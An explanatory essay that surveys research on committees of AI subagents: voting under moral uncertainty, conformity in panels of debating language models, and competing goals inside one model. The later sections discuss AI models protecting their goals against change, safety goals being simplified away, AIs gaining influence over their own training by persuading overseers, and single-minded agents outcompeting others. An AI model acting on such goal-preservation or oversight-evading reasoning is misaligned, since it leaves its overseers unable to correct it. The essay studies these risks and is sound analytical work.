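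A safety member is likely to have this problem, because it gives very low scores to disasters that barely affect the other members' scores. If driving off a bridge is always among the van's options, variance voting weakens the safety member's vote on ordinary questions such as how fast to drive in the rain. Removing options that every member rejects would help, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a single minor theory that scores the disaster highly would bring the option back.

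A theory's influence can also depend on what the agent is already doing. "Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" describes a deliberately constructed case with two paths and two theories of equal credence. Taking either path changes the spreads of the theories' values so that the theory favouring the other path wins. The agent keeps switching paths and training never settles, although choosing each path half the time would be stable. In the paper's experiments with variance voting, the spreads did settle.

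The agent could choose a theory at random for each decision, with probabilities equal to its credences. This would prevent one theory from having permanent control, but it would also give every theory an occasional chance to determine the agent's action, however extreme. If a theory with 0.1% credence recommended shutting down the internet forever, and the agent drew a new theory for each of 1,000 decisions, the chance of drawing that theory at least once would be 63%.

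Some voting systems also reward a member for splitting in two. Suppose the arbiter gives each theory a budget equal to its credence, and a vote of size v uses up v² of that budget. Deontology, with 40% credence, can then cast √0.4 = 0.63 votes and loses to utilitarianism, which has 60% and can cast 0.77. If deontology splits into two versions that have 20% each and agree about the trolley, together they cast 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and weighting its votes by credence afterwards. The choice of voting system would matter even more in an agent that can edit itself, since a module could gain power by copying itself.

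None of these voting systems gives a theory a veto. Once the spreads have settled, variance voting is equivalent to training a single learner on a weighted sum of the theories' rewards.

Both voting systems usually avoid the forecasting mistake that makes Pac-Boy stall. To show what that mistake can cause, Ecoffet and Lehman put a guard beside the large man, so that the agent had to lie to the guard before it could push him. Deontology penalizes the lie, but utilitarianism doesn't. With Q-learning, utilitarianism voted strongly for lying because its value estimates assumed that it would also control the next step. It then lost the vote on pushing. In many cases the agent lied and then let the trolley hit everyone, which was no better than doing nothing under utilitarianism and worse under deontology.

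### When several learners beat one

Despite these problems, a modular agent can outperform a single learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built agents with four bodily needs, like hunger and thirst. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each need's level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and falls a little with every step, so the agent has to keep moving between resources. One version used a single neural network with one combined reward. The other used four networks, one for each need, and added their Q-values. Each version had about 1.09 million parameters in total.

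The single network needed a long period of random exploration at the start to do well, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module controls the agent's actions, the agent goes to places the other modules wouldn't have chosen, and those modules learn from the experience.

The design of the rewards also helps explain why no module took over. Each module's reward is the decrease in the squared distance between its need's level and the target. Raising a level by 0.1 brings a reward of 0.79 when the need is 4 points short of its target but only 0.19 when it is 1 point short. A need's influence therefore grows with its distance from the target. All four needs also had the same target and units, so the scale problem never arose.

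The discount probably mattered too. The modules used Q-learning, so they could in principle have stalled like Pac-Boy. But a reward lost half its value with each step of delay, and in the example with three pieces of fruit, an agent stalls only if rewards keep more than half their value at each step. Dulberg and colleagues chose this discount because it suited the single network best.

In a second test, one need was fixed halfway through training at 20, a level the agents had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three needs near their targets, while the single network let them drift and didn't clearly recover. The paper presents this as evidence that modules are more robust, but the combined reward may explain much of the difference. To calculate it, each need's distance from its target is raised to the fourth power and the results are added up. The reward is the reduction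 in the square root of that sum. A need stuck 15 points too high adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum, which far outweighs what the other needs add.

Suppose the other three needs are each 1 point from their targets and one of them improves by 0.1. If the fourth need is also 1 point away, the single network gets a reward of about 0.088. If the fourth is stuck 20 points away, the reward is about 0.0008, more than 100 times smaller. In the modular agent, the module for the improving need gets 0.19 in both cases. The single network's reward formula can therefore let one need dominate, and separate rewards prevent that. A single network whose reward added the four squared distances would be a fairer comparison.

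A follow-up paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in a wider range of environments. The modular agents also kept meeting their needs well as the number of conflicting needs grew. The paper attributes their robustness partly to the exploration that comes from having several modules and partly to more efficient internal representations.

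### Experts without goals

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers consist of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Early in training, the router may by chance send more text to some experts than to others. Those experts improve faster, so the router sends them even more text, while the others learn almost nothing. Engineers call this routing collapse.

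One remedy adds a penalty to the training objective when the router uses the experts unevenly. Another makes small corrections to the routing scores, lowering them for overused experts and raising them for underused ones.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model all train on the same objective, so when one sits idle, capacity is wasted but no separate goal is lost. The same feedback loop could weaken an agent whose modules do have separate goals, if each module learned only when it chose the action. Arbi-Q avoids this by training every module at every step, whichever one chose the action.

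Balancing would help less in a committee whose members have different goals, because it evens out the workload over many decisions, regardless of which matter most. If the van had to let its safety module choose one route in three, the module might get its turns on empty roads and none during a storm.

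## Panels of language models whose members give way to one another

The committee that developers build most often today is a panel of whole language models. Each model answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise its own. After one or more rounds, the panel votes. Researchers call this multi-agent debate. A panel is a useful check only if its members notice different mistakes. They may not, either because similar training leads them to make the same mistakes from the start or because they adopt one another's answers once they talk.

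### What three opinions are worth

Suppose three models check a delivery van's routes, and any one of them can block a route. Each misses 10% of the dangerous routes. If their errors are independent, a dangerous route gets past all three 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they all miss the same routes, 10% of dangerous routes get through, and the second and third models add nothing. If blocking a route requires a majority instead, a dangerous route gets through when at least two models miss it, which happens 2.8% of the time with independent errors and still 10% with identical ones.

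Real panels fall in between. A standard estimate of how many independent votes a panel is worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of members and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. However large the panel grows, it is never worth more than 1/ρ votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, whenever one of the van's route checkers missed a danger, each of the others would miss it about 45% of the time. By the formula, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent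 errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Language models can make the same mistakes even when they never see one another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This weakens the case for improving a panel by choosing more accurate members.

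Mixing model families helps a little. Among 21 judges that labelled shopping data in *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Three members from one family would be worth 1.5 votes by the formula, and three from different families 1.8.

### Debate against a plain vote

Discussion could make up for shared errors if members recognized good arguments. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with five copies of one model on seven benchmarks, comparing a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the first answers averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate scored higher on some individual benchmarks.

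Choi and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about an idealized agent that counts each answer it reads as one more vote. Suppose the agent starts with the equivalent of 3 votes for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads the group's five answers, each also 60% likely to be right, and on average adds 3 right votes and 2 wrong ones. The total is now 6 to 4, so its chance of answering correctly is still 60% on average, though it may rise or fall in a particular debate. The theorem assumes that agents respond only to the number of answers, so it doesn't show whether real models can pick out the better argument.

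Small models often give up correct answers when they debate one another. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten groups of three for two rounds of debate. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was on general knowledge, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. Across the experiments, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong.

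Some of the change in models' answers during a debate might come from answering again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, therefore compared three debating copies of a model with three copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. They tested three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Debate improved on the first vote by about one percentage point in two models and by less in the third. The share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after reconsidering alone. In longer debates, the three copies' votes were together worth little more than one independent vote.

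Batra and colleagues also interrupted the models right after they had read the other answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answers that changed in debate had changed before the model wrote any reasoning, compared with 22% when the model reconsidered alone.

### One round is enough

Panels of models from different companies also end up agreeing. In Shu's *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether computer programs were correct. On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

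Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. A rule that sent every split vote to a person would have caught 16 errors before the debate but none afterwards. Using it before the debate would also have required about 160 unnecessary checks.

Shu then varied what the judges saw before their second verdict, using the 280 programs with usable answers in every condition.

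| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (first vote) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| No other verdicts, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Having the judges look again accounts for about four-fifths of the rise, and seeing the other judges' reasons adds only 4.3 points. Most first majorities were right, so judges that look again may often reach the majority's verdict on their own. But they also follow the verdicts they are shown, because when Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority.

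The effect on difficult cases is unknown because Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs, most of them contested. For each dropped program, at least one judge gave an unreadable answer.

### Giving in

Models differ widely in how often they abandon a correct answer when peers disagree. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" After a model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched to it 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%.

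Seeing its own earlier answer can make a model less likely to give way. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time, up from 8%. Hiding it had the opposite effect on Llama, which gave in 71% of the time, down from 90%, so showing members their first answers isn't a reliable remedy.

Ni and Zou also looked for the intermediate step (Spain, in the example) in the models' internal activity. With the earlier answer hidden, all four models showed traces of this step even while stating the majority's answer. A unanimous vote can therefore hide some disagreement, although a trace of the step doesn't prove that a model believes it. When copies of a model debated freely, counting the answers their internal activity favoured was generally no more accurate than counting the answers they stated.

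How much a model conforms also depends on who its peers are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed more to wrong answers from their own group than to those from an outside group. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record influenced answers more than its professional status did.

Stronger models tend to win even when no answer is correct. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a game with 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model started with its own meaningless five-letter label in memory. At each step, one random agent said a label and another added it to its memory, until the whole group used the same one. In all seven families tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the strongest model's label won most often. In the Gemma 4 family, it won 78% of the games. When the three models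 were similar in size but came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, with no clear leader.

The proposed explanation for larger models' dominance is that they repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently, so other agents' labels change their output less. Unlike dominance in modular reinforcement learners, this doesn't depend on the scale of a reward. A designer who saves money by using a small model as the safety member and a large one for the main task may therefore weaken the safety member's influence, even when its objections are sound.

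### Keeping members apart

The simplest remedy is to record every member's verdict and act on disagreements before any discussion. Shu tested a version of this by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its test cases. When the vote was replaced before the debate, the panel's decision changed in 8 of 2,037 substitutions. All 8 changes were improvements, but they involved only two programs. Replacing the vote after one round of debate changed no decisions, because a single vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three.

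Overruling the panel after the debate is riskier. Shu reports in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) that a language model that read the whole debate and could overturn the majority was right in only 42.7% of its reversals. A more cautious classifier trained for the task was right in 81.2% of its reversals.

Discussion can make a panel more accurate when its members are different models. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate the number of disks in a jar. The three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. Their consensus had a squared error (on a logarithmic scale) of 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of their first estimates. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. Discussion also improved the mixed groups' judgments of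 research papers and forecasts of World Cup results. In each task, however, one of the three models was more accurate alone than the mixed group, and it wasn't always the same model.

Discussion can improve a panel's estimate even as its members stop judging independently. Every group that judged papers reached agreement, although any member could have prevented it by holding out. When the models then privately rated the papers again, their average matched the agreed value exactly on 82 of 100 papers. The instruction to seek consensus probably contributed to this conformity.

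Designers can also change how members respond to one another. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), correct members in the minority joined a wrong majority 43.3% of the time in ordinary debates about school mathematics. A method that adjusts the relationships between debaters as the group's state changes cut this to 12.5%. Wrong members also joined a correct majority more often, 84.2% of the time instead of 65.2%, so the method didn't simply make members less likely to change their answers. These results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B.

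### Opposed positions

In most of these panels, the members share one task, so a member sacrifices no goal by dropping its answer for a better one. The experiments therefore test whether members' judgements stay independent, but not whether a member with a separate goal would keep its veto.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a conflict of goals by using political questions with no correct answer. Twenty-five copies of a small model were given different roles and opinions on topics such as abortion and immigration, with 12 on each side and one neutral. The agents discussed a topic for ten rounds, and a separate model scored each agent's position from −1 to 1. In 53 of 108 discussions, every agent that still held a position ended up on the same side.

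As a control, the same agents wrote ten rounds of replies alone. Fadel and colleagues also tried three remedies. In the first, agents wrote both a private and a public reply and were prompted to rely on their own view. In the second, agents had to reason from their assigned role. The third grouped the arguments by side, accepted a change of position only if it happened regardless of which side came first, and showed agents that hadn't changed position a devil's advocate argument for the opposite view.

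| Condition | Variance of positions |
| --- | --- |
| First round | 0.573 |
| Round 10, each agent alone | 0.324 |
| Round 10, ordinary discussion | 0.113 |
| Round 10, private replies (public positions) | 0.179 |
| Round 10, reasoning from a role | 0.187 |
| Round 10, balanced arguments and devil's advocate | 0.226 |

The agents lost much of their variety without any contact, and discussion removed most of the rest. Every remedy helped, but even the best left less variety than the agents kept when they were alone. The remedies mostly delayed the loss of half the variance by about one round. The private replies ended with a variance of only 0.169, so privacy didn't preserve a hidden minority. The combined remedy did best, but the experiment can't separate the effect of assigned dissent from that of the remedy's other parts.

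Even here, the members had little reason to hold their positions. The prompt told each agent how strongly to word its position in the first round but not in later ones, and no agent gained or lost anything from the outcome. A safety member might hold out longer if it had a lasting goal and could block a decision without persuading anyone.

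## Competing goals inside one trained model

A single trained model may have competing goals that nobody chose, whereas the developer of a panel chooses its members and can count them. The model first learns from text by millions of people who wanted different things. Training then rewards it for being helpful, honest, cautious and brief, which sometimes conflict. If these goals act like members of a committee, one might hold another back. But nobody designed the rule that combines them, so it is unclear whether any goal can block anything, or whether it still could as the model becomes more capable.

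### Members as sets of probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) develop a mathematical theory of such committees. They describe each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, just as a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. They interpret a high probability as a preference, so an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to stroking one. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because language models learn by maximizing the log probability of their training text.

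One way to combine members is to take a weighted average of their probabilities. Another is to raise each member's probability to the power of its weight, multiply the results and rescale the products so that they add up to 1. This weighted product matches the last step in most neural networks, which adds up scores and converts the totals into probabilities, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

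As under Garrabrant's product rule, any member with some weight can veto an outcome by giving it a zero. But the last step of a neural network never produces an exact zero, so the veto's strength depends on the member's weight. Suppose a helpfulness member would give out dangerous instructions half the time, and a caution member would do so one time in a million. With equal weights, the group gives them out about 0.1% of the time. If the caution member has only a tenth of the total weight, that rises to 20%.

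### When every member gains

In this theory, a member benefits from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own. Lee and colleagues ask when every member can benefit at once.

Two members can't both gain when there are only two possible outcomes, because the combined probability of each outcome always falls between the probabilities the two members give it. For example, if one member gives a polite reply 60% of the time and the other 90%, an equally weighted product of their probabilities gives 79%. The first member gains 0.08, but the second loses 0.25 because its preferred outcome is now less likely than when it acted alone. If the members favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

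Averaging can't benefit every member either, however many outcomes there are. It amounts to picking a member at random and using its choice, so each member sometimes gets an outcome to which it assigns a very low probability, and the logarithm turns that into a large loss. Lee and colleagues prove that the weighted total of the members' gains is always negative unless the members are identical.

With three or more outcomes, the product can benefit every member. The paper's general construction gives the following numbers for two equally weighted members deciding how to answer a medical question.

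| Reply | Helpfulness member | Caution member | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer with a warning | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| Answer without a warning | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.1% |
| Refuse | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1.1% |
| Change in each member's utility | | | −0.23 | +0.13 |

Both members rate the first reply highest. Each has a second choice that the other rates very low, and the product nearly eliminates both second choices.

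Some groups can't be reconciled by any choice of weights. Suppose three members each give 90% probability to a different reply and 5% to each of the other two. No set of positive weights makes the group give any reply as much as 90%, so every member loses. Lee and colleagues prove that irreconcilable groups exist for any number of members.

These theorems compare membership with what a member does now, not with the best it could do alone, so a member that benefits from the committee might still prefer to leave. In the table, the helpfulness member gains because the group almost always gives the reply that this member already liked best. It would gain more, about 0.23, by always giving that reply on its own. The result for two outcomes also depends on assuming that a member's behavior matches its preferences. Lee and colleagues show that if the two can differ, both members can gain even with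 two outcomes.

The theory can't show that a particular model contains a committee. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros can be written as the product of any number of different members. A model that picks each of two replies half the time can be described as one member that splits 90 to 10 and another that splits 10 to 90, as two members at 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, or as a single member that splits evenly. The choice of description also affects which members benefit, because a member that gains from joining can always be split into two parts, one of which loses, without changing what the group does.

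### Luigi and Waluigi

Users of language models have noticed that training a model to have a desirable trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues offer an explanation based on weights.

A model might have three members: Luigi, who favours a friendly reply by 9 to 1, Waluigi, who favours a hostile one by 9 to 1, and a neutral third member. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the neutral member to Luigi raises the odds of a friendly reply by about 25%. For the model's overall behaviour to stay the same, Waluigi must also gain a tenth. More generally, the theorem implies that if Luigi's weight rises while the model's probabilities stay close to what they were, either members opposed to Luigi gain weight or members that agree with Luigi lose some.

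Fine-tuning often penalizes a model for straying far from its earlier behaviour, so the assumption is reasonable up to a point. But people who train a model to be friendly usually want it to become friendlier than it was. If they allow enough change, Luigi's weight can increase without any increase in Waluigi's.

A second theorem shows that, when only a small, fixed amount of change is permitted, bringing out Waluigi on purpose and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. Both results are approximations for small changes. Lee and colleagues caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for directions in a probability model and need not match any circuit or persona inside a real model. The theorems are a possible explanation of the effect, but not evidence that it arises this way in trained models.

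The theory also describes a model at a single time step. It covers how members combine to produce the next output and what a small change in their weights would do. It doesn't cover members that try to influence later training or a model that rewrites itself.

### Simplifying goals and protecting them

Ngo's earlier *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent might come to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. Systematization can also turn out well, as when an AI comes to see obedience and human morality as special cases of doing what people would want under ideal conditions.

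The opposing force is conservatism, the tendency of existing goals to persist. Ordinary training contributes to both forces. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, which favours the network's existing goals, but it also tends towards simple solutions. An agent that understands its situation has another reason to preserve its goals, because it can foresee that a version of itself with new goals would not work towards its current ones.

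A goal that doesn't fit with the others may be especially likely to be discarded as a model simplifies its values. If the model merges nine of its ten values into one, the tenth accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so further simplification may remove it. A safety goal that conflicts with most of what the model does could disappear this way, though Ngo doesn't discuss that case.

One commenter on the essay doubted that a mind would want to simplify its values. The commenter argued that if it cares about three things and discovers a single principle behind them, it can use the principle as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone with rules against lying and causing harm has no settled answer when the rules conflict, and working one out changes what the rules mean. Another commenter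 thought that people could settle such conflicts by adding exceptions, just as a chess expert's rules become more detailed with experience, and this would make values more complicated instead of simpler.

The first commenter did accept one reason to delete a value. If the other values always outvote it, an agent can save effort by removing it without changing any decision. For a safety goal, this holds only if the agent is right that the goal will always be outvoted. A delivery van whose safety goal has lost every vote on dry roads might delete it before the first storm, when it could have changed a decision.

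### Goals that bargain

In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo suggests that the two forces compromise through bargaining. Conservatism alone can't be enough, because an agent's concepts change as it learns. For example, a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven has to drop or adapt that goal if they conclude that souls don't exist.

The proposal rests on three assumptions, and Ngo raises difficulties with each.

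- Goals act like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. Ngo finds this plausible for something as broad as a worldview, but less so for simpler drives.
- The agent also has a goal of systematizing its goals, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they develop. But gradient descent doesn't ask for consent. Ngo replies that AIs may gain influence over their own training by producing the data, choosing what to explore or persuading the people in charge.
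- Outside incentives don't determine what the agent does, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

If the assumptions hold, a simple goal could keep its influence long after others became more sophisticated, because it secured that influence early. Outside monitoring could also help a subagent that sides with humans, even if the monitoring never directly rewards that subagent's goal. The subagent could threaten to report the others, and might gain influence without ever doing so. In the extreme case, the wish to systematize would have overwhelming bargaining power, and the agent would have a single simple goal.

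Ngo has no solution to the problem of making the agreements binding. In the model, John and David could sign a contract about pizza on the assumption that someone would enforce it. Inside a developing mind, a later version will often have strong reasons to break an earlier version's promise, particularly one made out of ignorance. The earlier version also knows too little to predict whether the later one will keep the promise.

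Ngo suggests that symmetry might lead an agent to keep its earlier versions' promises. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has to expect its future self to do the same, so all its versions gain from a habit of keeping them. The later version also has more resources, so keeping the promises may take only a small share of them. But the argument is weaker for an agent that can write its successor's goals directly, because it doesn't have to rely on the successor's loyalty. The agent could also decide to break only the promises that rested on mistakes, which would include many made by a less capable version.

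Letting every goal influence every decision has drawbacks too. Ngo compares the result to an ageing organization whose departments have become so entangled that it no longer works well. Clear boundaries between the goals' responsibilities or occasional reorganization could prevent this, but there is little assurance that a reorganization controlled by some goals would serve the others.

### Whether one goal squeezes out the rest

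A more pessimistic view is that bargaining won't matter because one kind of goal always wins. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes this hypothesis in a comment on Anna Salamon's 2024 essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (A VNM-agent, or von Neumann-Morgenstern agent, maximizes expected utility with a fixed utility function.) Under this hypothesis, if an agent cares a lot about behaving virtuously and a little about the state of the world in the distant future, the second concern will override the first as the agent gets smarter and reflects more.

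One argument for this is that virtue and docility become vague when examined closely, so a clever agent can talk itself out of them, while a preferred state of the world is easier to pin down. Byrnes isn't convinced. People usually expect goals to be stable because an agent judges any plan to change itself by its present preferences. An agent that wants to be honest would rate a plan to stop caring about honesty poorly, just as an agent that wants paperclips would rate a plan to stop caring about future paperclips poorly. Byrnes thinks many kinds of preference, perhaps most, are stable in this way.

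He accepts that one desire can still displace another in the same agent, particularly when the agent identifies with the first but not the second. The self-protection argument doesn't cover this case because it treats the agent's preferences as a whole. A plan to drop honesty scores well on every goal that honesty hinders. Unless honesty has a veto over such plans, whether the agent keeps it depends on how much weight it has against those goals.

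Competition between agents is a separate threat. Other things being equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. Byrnes accepts this and hopes to offset the advantage, for example by limiting the resources such AIs can get. A commenter in the same discussion was less sure that single-minded agents would take over. They suggested that an AI that wanted to map one branch of mathematics might do better by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, because it wouldn't have to supervise them. The future would then contain many minds that didn't share its goal.

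Salamon suspects that there are several simple ways to be a mind, each stable for a time, and that the expected utility maximizer is only one. Minds that try to be like it get better at imitating it, and the same might be true of the other ways. She wonders whether language models that scheme to protect their goals do so because any clever mind would, or because their training data is full of predictions that they will.

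Her tentative example of an alternative is an economy. It has no fixed utility function, because people with different goals gain and lose money, yet it gets better at producing what people want. She admits that she can't explain how an economy protects itself from invaders and thieves, but she also can't explain how a utility maximizer stops new goals from taking over parts of its processor. Theorems about stable agents usually assume that such problems don't arise. Her argument makes it less certain that every mind ends up with one goal, but it doesn't show that any particular committee is stable.

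### Preferences that fit together

Experiments can at least test whether larger models behave more as if they had a single goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times, in both orders, then looked for one set of utilities that would predict the answers.

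These utilities predicted larger models' answers more accurately than smaller models' answers. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The utilities that larger models assigned to gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

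Mazeika and colleagues obtained a result relevant to conservatism when they added outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things would later reverse. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strong preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

These results don't rule out a committee. A model that adds up ten goals with fixed weights would look perfectly coherent, as John and David do once they have signed their contract. The test can't easily detect a veto either, because its questions don't include a current state that the model could refuse to leave, the way the van's committee refuses to leave its current route.

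Because the model must answer "A" or "B", it also can't decline to rank two outcomes. If its answers split evenly, the method treats the outcomes as roughly tied. Slightly improving one of them would help show whether the model values them equally or has no ranking between them, as in Thornley's comparison of short and long runs.

### Errors that don't add up to a goal

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how models fail by running them on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, as it would if a model consistently pursued the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes. The paper defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

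In the coding tasks, for example, the error depends on which tests a model's program passes. If the program fails a test on every run, the error is all bias. If it passes on 70% of runs, the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so incoherence is 0.21 / (0.09 + 0.21) = 70%. For a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that improves from a 50% pass rate to 90% therefore becomes more incoherent by this measure, although it fails far less often.

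The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Part of this is because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared within single questions. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was clearly more incoherent, although both were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected.

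Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

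Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training rewarded the wrong thing in any meaningful way. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can have consistent preferences on average and still act on them erratically. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many short answers, which removes most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured over long tasks. Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

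High variance could come from a committee whose members take turns in control, or from noise. The pattern within each run might show which. Suppose a model takes the risky option in half of all steps, over runs of ten steps each. If one of two members controls each run from start to finish, every run will be entirely risky or entirely safe. If each step is an independent coin toss, only about one run in 500 will be entirely risky or entirely safe. Neither study reports a test like this.

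Variance makes a veto less reliable, whatever causes it. If a model's caution stops a dangerous action 95% of the time, it has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. Similarly, if the model evaluates each action three times independently and any refusal blocks it, the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts falls to 0.6%. This works only for decisions that the model can reconsider before it acts, since it often can't undo an action in the world and try again.

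## Rules that decide on their own replacement

In a designed committee, the program at least specifies each veto. If the committee can edit its own program, some rule must also decide whether a veto stays, and the obvious candidate is the rule the committee already uses. Economists have worked out what happens when human voters use their current rule to decide whether to replace it. The van examples below apply those results to subagents, which is an inference.

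### Thresholds that voters want to change

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) describes a voting rule by its threshold, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. In a committee of ten, a threshold of 6 is majority rule and 10 gives every member a veto. Members choose the threshold before they know which proposals will come up. They know only how likely each member is to support a change, and each member wants to get its way as often as possible. A threshold is self-stable if no other threshold would get enough votes under the existing one to replace it.

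Suppose four of the ten members support 1% of changes and six support 99%. The six prefer a threshold of 4. If exactly three members support a change, they almost certainly all belong to the six, so each of the six has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If exactly four support it, that chance is nearly two-thirds. By similar reasoning, the four cautious members prefer a threshold of 8. Majority rule doesn't last, because the six have just enough votes to lower the threshold. Thresholds of 7 and 8 last, but 10 doesn't, because all ten members, even the cautious ones, would rather have 8.

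Some committees have no self-stable threshold. In one with five members, three each support half of all changes, the fourth supports 3/8 and the fifth 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of 2, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4. When the threshold is 2, the last two members have enough votes to raise it to 3, and the first three then have enough to lower it back to 2.

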